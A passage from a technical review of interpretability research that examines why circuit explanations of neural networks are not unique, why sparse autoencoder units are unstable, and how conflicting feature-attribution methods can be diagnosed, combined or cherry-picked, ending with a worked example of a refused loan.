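If we treat interpretations as the same when they agree on every neuron's value for each of the four inputs, only six of the 24 remain. These six conflict because each one reduces three levels of activation to two. A description that kept all three levels would be compatible with all six, but it would not be an algorithm made of simple logic gates.

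Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

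Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full network.

Méloux and colleagues are undecided about whether uniqueness matters. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network is enough for that purpose, but understanding the network may require stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough, since there is little reason to dismiss a completely different circuit just because it has one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component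 out, and testing explanations against several criteria at once. But they doubt that a unique explanation is always achievable, and compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different basic quantities.

The result is more troubling than the variety of answers that van Fraassen's theory allows, because that variety comes from asking different questions. Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the form of the answer fixed, and their criteria were still too weak to determine one answer.

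### Nearly separate circuits in a language model

Two very different circuits for the same task are enough to show that a circuit explanation is not unique, even though nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such pairs in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The main task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and not "John".

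They used an existing method that learns which edges to keep, and added a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit already found. This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each output the right name every time with all other edges switched off, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other tasks and variants, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

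The 20 circuits found by repeated searches had 11 edges in common. Those 11 edges alone solved over 90% of the examples, and three of them alone solved 86.7%. The full model depends on these three edges jointly, but not on any particular one. Removing any one made almost no difference, while removing any two reduced the model's accuracy to about 31%. With all three forbidden, the search could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, although it could find one for each of the two word orders in the prompts.

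### Seven choices by the analyst

Chen, Jin and colleagues deliberately looked for different circuits, while Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often ordinary choices of method would lead to different conclusions. The EU's AI Act motivated Mahale's study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such documentation is of little use if another competent analyst would have explained the same system differently.

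Mahale used GPT-2 small and the same task, and varied seven choices:

- the procedure for scoring edges
- what replaces a component that the analyst removes
- how the analyst alters prompts to obtain replacement values
- the measure of a circuit's performance
- the threshold for accepting a circuit
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. One scoring procedure didn't run, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it is distributed. Mahale calculated how often two combinations gave different statements:

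| What the two analysts have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model and task | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| What replaces removed components | 70.1% |
| The measure of performance | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit, with statements about layers only | 27.1% |

The most common statement, which fit 41% of circuits, was that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in early layers. The next most common, which fit 28%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges.

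Much of the disagreement came from comparing large circuits with small ones, as the last row shows. But that row also includes circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, which always led to the same statement. At each size up to 2,000 edges, 34% to 58% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often on average, so the discovered circuits contained some information about the model.

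These figures are better evidence of how reliable current practice is than of whether good explanations are unique. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They would have failed the test of Méloux and colleagues. They probably passed Mahale's threshold because more than half of the accepted circuits came from a measure called comprehensiveness, which checks whether removing a circuit harms the model, not whether the circuit can do the task alone. The results also cover only one model and one task.

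### When part of a group of neurons is enough

A more direct test for alternatives is to take one group of neurons and try every part of it. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire describes language models whose neurons are mostly understandable. In one example, a model correctly answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" after 18 neurons related to the film are removed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary.

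Yavuz used smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 possible subsets, replacing the activations in each subset with those from a simpler question. In this example, the simpler question was "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the answer counted as reversed if the model came to prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

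| Model | Answers reversed by all 12 neurons | Fewest neurons that reverse the Lion King answer | Reversed answers for which two separate subsets each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never reversed an answer. The neurons that did reverse an answer also did so when Yavuz rephrased the question, but they had much less effect on other questions.

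Alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 reversed answers with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect this, though. If the neurons' effects added up and all favoured the same answer, two separate subsets could each reverse that answer only if the 12 neurons together changed the margin by more than twice its size, which is easier when the margin is small. In the experiments, combined effects were usually somewhat smaller than the sum of the separate ones, so the limit isn't exact. Still, whether a group of neurons looks unique depends partly on how large a change the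 test requires.

The result also depends on the kind of intervention. In another experiment, on capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal reduced the margin by 27%, while removing random neurons had no effect. But replacing their activations with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the neurons were about equally active for every question. The model relied on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they contained information about a particular city. As with masking input features, setting an activation to zero and replacing it with a typical value test different things.

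### Several circuits or one redundant network

A network may have several circuits that do the same thing. The correct explanation then lists all of them, so finding more than one doesn't have to mean that the explanation is uncertain. For example, a function that returns 1 if either a or b is 1 has two sufficient reasons for its output at (1, 1). One person might name only a and another only b, but the complete explanation is that either one is enough.

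Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, provide the best evidence for this view. They studied a task in which a model receives a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue it with D. They drew one sample of words from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed sample, and searched for a circuit three times for each of the five samples. Across five models, this gave 75 circuits.

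The circuits differed between frequency bands, but edges found with one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the circuits for the two rules. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, so finding different circuits doesn't show that the models process rare and common words differently. The tests didn't cover differences within a component, so the models might still treat rare words differently at that level.

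Mahale rejects the redundancy objection for the GPT-2 circuits. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what two circuits' accuracies would produce by chance, was only 0.015, so circuits tended to succeed on different prompts. Mahale argues that interchangeable circuits would have agreed more. But two circuits that guess will have a kappa of about zero, and many of the small circuits did little better than guessing. For accurate circuits, a low kappa means that their few errors were unrelated, which doesn't show that they reach the right answers in different ways. The measurement therefore doesn't refute the redundancy objection for circuits that do the task.

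Chen, Jin and colleagues go further and describe their circuits as alternative mechanisms that are all active while the model runs normally. By contrast, the backup components that earlier researchers found take over only after the main ones fail. But one of Chen and Jin's results makes it doubtful that the two main circuits are independent. When they removed the 1,158-edge circuit, the model's accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the network prevents the second circuit from working.

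Their theoretical explanation also suggests a less interesting reason for alternative circuits. Each edge adds something to the output, and a circuit is a selection of edges whose contributions add up to roughly the right result. Thirty edges allow more than a billion selections, so many will come close enough to give the same answer. Some of these may work in isolation without corresponding to anything the full model does. Similarly, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

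A list of circuits is the right explanation only if the network really uses each of them. Given fixed criteria, the complete list of circuits that meet them is unique by definition, but a list of thousands of overlapping circuits would be hard to understand. Bayat Makou and colleagues take a more useful approach by testing which differences between circuits matter. Where they find none that do, one description of the shared computation can replace the list.

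### Disagreement about the units

Researchers also disagree about what the parts of a circuit should be. Neurons seemed unsuitable because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to find better units. It turns the first network's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Papers usually call the entries in this list "features", but they are called latents here to avoid confusion with input features.

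Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoding and decoding weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B.

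Some latents that appeared in only one autoencoder were easy to interpret, so any single training run probably misses meaningful units. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others. Agreement rose with longer training and fell as the number of latents grew. Autoencoders with an older type of sparsity penalty agreed more, and earlier studies of smaller ones had found more than 90% of latents in common.

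Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way to divide up a network's activity but not a list of the units it truly uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues reached a similar view in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. Smaller ones miss some information, while latents in larger ones can often be broken down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task, unless another method can find the true units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders can function alike even when their latents are not reproducible.

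Some researchers have responded by making autoencoders more consistent. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work that trained two autoencoders with different starting weights, forced them to align, and got better results. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Archetypal SAE, a method that aims to find stable units in vision models. Consistency helps anyone who wants to repeat an analysis, but it can't by itself show that the units belong to the network, because a method can be consistent by always making the same arbitrary choice.

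Cammarata proposes doing without autoencoders, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons, which came mostly from flaws in older networks and weak tools. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, most neurons had one main function, often with related secondary ones. Goodfire has also published the opposite view, that neurons don't always correspond to individual computations and that it isn't obvious how to divide a network into parts.

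If Cammarata is right, the instability of autoencoders comes from the autoencoders, not the networks. But clear units wouldn't guarantee a unique circuit, since Yavuz worked directly with neurons and still found separate groups that had the same effect.

### The search for a complete account

A complete description of a network would include every route and how the routes interact, so researchers wouldn't have to choose among circuits. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards such a description. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from this goal towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so reading their outputs may no longer be enough to catch problems. Another is the growing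 need to find out why models misbehave. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

These decisions suggest that analysts will have to work with partial explanations for some time, which is when the choice between circuits arises. The decisions aren't evidence that a complete account wouldn't be unique, because Lindsey's reasons concern the safety of current models, and an account could be unique but too long for anyone to write down or understand.

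Others are trying to make networks simpler instead, by training them to have few connections. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, circuits in these sparse models are often simple enough to understand fully in a day, although randomly chosen parts of them are much less clear. Fewer connections should also leave fewer alternative circuits, but a sparse model is a different network from an ordinary one, so no one can infer from it how the ordinary one works. Even a single, fully understood mechanism wouldn't determine how to rank the inputs, as the three-feature example showed.

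## How to compare and combine explanation methods

People who use explanation methods already have to choose between conflicting rankings. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists and found that 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

### How practitioners choose

A separate online study tested what people do when this happens. The paper's introduction lists 24 participants, but the section on the study describes 25, of whom 13 worked in academia and 12 in industry. Later counts of their answers also add up to 25.

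Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. The two charts in a pair came from different explanation methods, and both explained why a neural network had rated a COMPAS defendant as high-risk. Participants judged how much the charts agreed. Unless they thought the charts agreed completely, they also chose which one they would rely on or answered "it depends".

In 68% of responses, participants said the charts mostly or completely disagreed. According to the appendix, Krishna and colleagues picked the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, so a typical defendant would probably have produced more disagreement.

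When methods disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, but gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. The most common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Some participants chose KernelSHAP because they knew it better.

None of these reasons concerns what the participants wanted to find out, and they had no task in the study that could have determined it. One participant who answered "it depends" did say that the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline or the model's immediate local behaviour.

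Choosing an explanation by intuition can also hide faults. Another participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and suspected that the data was biased. Someone who rejected that chart as implausible would have missed this sign of possible bias.

The paper's best-known figure from this study is that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven of the 12 had personal rules, and five didn't know what to do. The other two participants used measures such as faithfulness.

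### Diagnosing a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a short procedure for investigating a disagreement before drawing conclusions from it:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps haven't revealed a difference.

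The procedure would catch many of the disagreements in published experiments. For example, in several of their tests, Krishna and colleagues compared a gradient with a method that measures change from a baseline.

An analyst should also compare the methods' rules for dividing credit, including the path if a method uses one. In the three-feature model, occlusion and Shapley values explain the same output with the same baseline and masking, and both calculations are exact. They still rank the features differently because occlusion gives x₁ and x₂ each full credit for their interaction, while Shapley values split it.

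If an analyst changes one setting at a time, the disagreement between explanation methods can measure a property of the model. For example, the gap between the occlusion score and the Shapley value of x₁ is half of x₁'s interaction with x₂, and would be zero in an additive model. Sarpong and Commey therefore go too far when they argue that a disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings and not the model.

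To make such comparisons possible, Sarpong and Commey also offer a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions:

| Part | What the study should state |
|---|---|
| Question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; the baseline |
| Method | The value function or perturbations; the path or sampling design; the axioms satisfied; the number of samples, random seeds and remaining error |
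| Evidence | Whether the scores change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised; a test of faithfulness or stability; known weaknesses in this setting |

Their example report on a credit-risk model shows how easily such a list can omit a source of error. It describes TreeSHAP's calculation as exact, with no sampling error, but the calculation uses 1,000 reference rows randomly sampled from the training data. The scores are exact only for those rows, and another sample would give slightly different ones.

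### Averaging explanations

Averaging is a sensible response to random error. If K explanations estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the variance of their average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging five explanations with independent errors reduces the variance to 20% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 60%, and averaging more can never reduce it below 50%. Averaging repeated runs of LIME with fixed settings is therefore useful, but adding a method similar to one already in the average helps much less.

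Averaging has a further attraction if the user doesn't know which method to trust. For scores a₁, …, a_K with average ā, and any target t,

(1/K) Σ ‖aₖ − t‖² = ‖ā − t‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖aₖ − ā‖²

The last term can't be negative, so the averaged explanation is at least as close to the target as the individual methods are on average. This advantage grows as the methods disagree more.

But the average can be worse than the method suited to the user's question. The five methods' scores for the three-feature model average 1.9, 3.7 and 2.5. If the user wants Shapley values, this average has a squared error of 5.0, compared with 9.6 for a typical method. Occlusion (4.5), Integrated Gradients (0.5) and the Shapley calculation itself (0) all have smaller errors than the average.

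The averaged scores are also hard to interpret. The 3.7 for x₂ is not its slope, the effect of removing it, or its share of the interaction. The ranking also depends on which methods the analyst includes. Averaging all five puts x₂ first, but without the gradient and gradient times input, the averages for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1.8, 2.2 and 2.5, so x₃ comes first.

Instead of taking a plain average, some systems, such as the one Elangovan and Ting describe, called AGREE, weight attributions by the confidence of each explanation method. They object that if two methods support opposite conclusions, a composite score doesn't show which one to base a decision on. Weighting doesn't solve this problem, because a method can precisely estimate a quantity the user didn't ask for. DASH averages one method's scores over retrained models, so it at least combines scores that measure the same quantity.

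### Training models to produce agreement

Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the model instead of the explanations. During training, they rewarded a network for agreement between its gradient and Integrated Gradients explanations. The loss to minimise is

(1 − λ) · (prediction loss) − λ · (μ · Spearman + (1 − μ) · Pearson)

Here λ sets the importance of agreement and μ sets the balance between the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would penalise agreement, so the intended sign must be a minus. Ranks change in jumps, which gives no useful gradient for training, so the method uses a smooth approximation.

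On California Housing data that the network hadn't seen in training, with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. If there are no ties, that is a rise in Kendall's tau from 0.12 to 0.58.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained with μ = 0.75 on three tabular datasets.

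| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

On California Housing, the network with λ = 0.5 lost half of its accuracy advantage over a linear model, even though the drop in accuracy looks small. When training used Pearson's correlation alone, with the same λ, accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

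Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether consensus training had made the explanations meaningless by doubling the number of features with random ones and counting how often a random feature ranked in the top five. Random rankings would place at least one there in over 98% of cases. Consensus training reduced the rate from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing. The rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on California Housing, although the paper found no systematic increase. The test can detect explanations that highlight useless features, but not whether the useful ones are in the right order.

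Agreement training and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, both made the networks closer to linear, but weight decay hardly improved agreement. This may be partly because the gradient and Integrated Gradients can rank features differently even in a linear model. The two methods agree more reliably if a few weights are much larger than the rest, but the paper doesn't report whether the trained networks developed such weights.

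A lender that deploys a network trained this way benefits because the choice of explanation method matters less. But agreement between methods is now weak evidence that they are faithful, because the training rewarded agreement directly. As with the models that Jukić and colleagues retrained, agreement also can't show which explanation of the original network was right. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test whether people make better judgements with these models.

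### Showing several explanations together

Another response is to leave the disagreement visible. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side for a random forest. Each method has a grid with features as rows, ranges of values as columns, and colour showing the average attribution. Squares on the grid show how many of the forest's decision rules use each range.

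On German Credit, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME all associated long loans and large amounts with bad credit risk, and the rules generally supported this. The three methods also agreed on "other installment plans", but the rules indicated the opposite effect. For age, TreeSHAP and LIME gave clear negative scores to several middle and older groups, while KernelSHAP's scores were close to neutral.

The display can show a user where to investigate, but not what caused a disagreement. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so the difference in their results for age could come from masking, reference data or sampling error. The squares count rules regardless of how many applicants each rule affects. A rule deep in a tree may apply to hardly anyone, so a conflict between the squares and the colours doesn't necessarily mean an attribution is wrong.

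There is little evidence that such displays improve decisions. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues interviewed three experts while they used the tool with weather data. All three agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction. The meteorologist, who had no background in explanation methods, found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions. The study didn't measure whether the tool improved their decisions.

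*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) cites work by Bove and colleagues suggesting that loan applicants can benefit from several explanations. This benefit seems most likely when each explanation comes with the question it answers. Participants in Krishna's study also saw two explanations side by side, and many relied on reputation or habit.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

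*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan may prefer the explanation that is hardest to contest, and it usually controls the model, the explanation method and its settings.

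Goethals and colleagues describe three ways to obtain a convenient explanation without altering the model: switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a random method until it gives a suitable result. The chosen explanation can still be technically correct. Suppose that each run has a 20% chance of leaving a sensitive feature out of the main reasons, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten runs leaves it out is

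1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

In Goethals and colleagues' main example, eight counterfactual algorithms each found a change that would have led to approval for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and another changed only their other investments. Goethals and colleagues conclude that a lender could include any feature in an explanation by switching algorithms. For this applicant, though, sex appeared in only one explanation. That explanation changed all 14 features at once, so it gives little reason to think that sex affected the decision.

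*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher on the provider's own criterion. In its example, a lender, Bob, has said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes. He tells Alice that she would have got a loan with a higher income and two more years of work, but changing her gender alone would also have been enough. By his own criterion, he should have given her the gender explanation.

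Bob could avoid this charge by choosing the criterion after seeing the results. In another example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused. These are two of the available counterfactuals:

| Changes | Number of changes | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The first is best if we want the fewest changes, and the second is best if we want the shortest distance. Both criteria are standard, so an auditor who is told only about distance has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

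An audit can miss a false claim about how a provider chooses explanations. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed to minimise the number of changes but secretly avoided sex, relationship and marital status. In a census dataset, the explanations for the first ten people were all consistent with the claim, but eight of the first 100 were not. An auditor who drew ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

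Random variation also makes manipulation harder to detect. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, runs that couldn't change sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than unrestricted runs, so an auditor can't assume that a manipulated explanation will look worse.

For this reason, Hinns and colleagues recommend constraining the procedure in advance instead of relying on detection afterwards. A lender would have to register the model, method, settings, random seed, ranking criterion and tie-breaking rule before explaining any decision. The reporting checklist alone isn't enough, because it records the method the lender used but not the alternatives it tried and discarded.

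Elangovan and Ting propose similar rules for medical AI. Manufacturers would name their attribution method when they apply for approval and revalidate the product if they change the method. Research papers that make claims about explanations would report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. Otherwise, someone could advertise InceptionV3's high overlap with LayerCAM and omit its lower overlap with Grad-CAM++.

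These rules leave some room for manipulation. A company can test many methods privately and register the most flattering, or report two methods that it knows will agree. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the method for the company. Bordt and colleagues argue that it is usually better to test a model's decisions directly than to test its explanations. An auditor with access to Bob's model, for instance, could change each applicant's recorded gender and count how many decisions change.

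### A refused loan

A simple invented case shows how a lender could deal with two conflicting explanations. Its model gives each applicant the score

income + 3 · history − 8 · missed payments

with income in thousands of dollars and credit history in years. It approves scores of at least 60. The applicant scores 46 and is refused. One explanation uses Shapley values with an approved applicant as the baseline, and the other uses the gradient.

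| Feature | Applicant | Approved baseline | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit history | 3 | 8 | −15 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 0 | −8 |

Missed payments rank last by size in the first explanation and first in the second. Both methods explain the same score with the same features, and neither approximates. The rankings differ because the Shapley values compare the applicant with someone else, while the gradient gives the effect of one more unit of each feature.

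If the applicant asks why they were refused when this other person was approved, the Shapley values apply, and the main reason is the applicant's shorter credit history. A missed payment can't explain the difference because both people have one.

If the applicant wants to know how to get approved, the gradient is more useful, but its ranking of the features isn't, because it depends on the units. If the lender measured credit history in months, the gradient for credit history would fall from 3 to 0.25, below the gradient for income. Instead of ranking features, the lender should work out which realistic changes would add the missing 14 points. If the missed payment leaves the applicant's record within a year, that adds 8 points, and the extra year of history adds 3. Another $3,000 of income would add the last 3. With a non-linear model, the lender would have to run the model on the changed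 application to check that these changes are enough.

An applicant who suspects sex discrimination needs evidence beyond these two explanations. Sex isn't an input to this model, so it gets no score in either explanation, but the model could still disadvantage women through income or credit history. To check for this, the lender would have to compare outcomes for men and women.

The lender can therefore tell the applicant both why the application was refused and how to get approved, and label each explanation with the question it answers. Averaging the two would not help the applicant understand the refusal or get approved.

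As with the notices that American lenders must send, the main reason still depends on the baseline. If the approved applicant used for comparison had an income of 59 but the same history and missed payments, the whole shortfall would come from income. The lender should therefore choose the baseline before it knows which reason would be more convenient.
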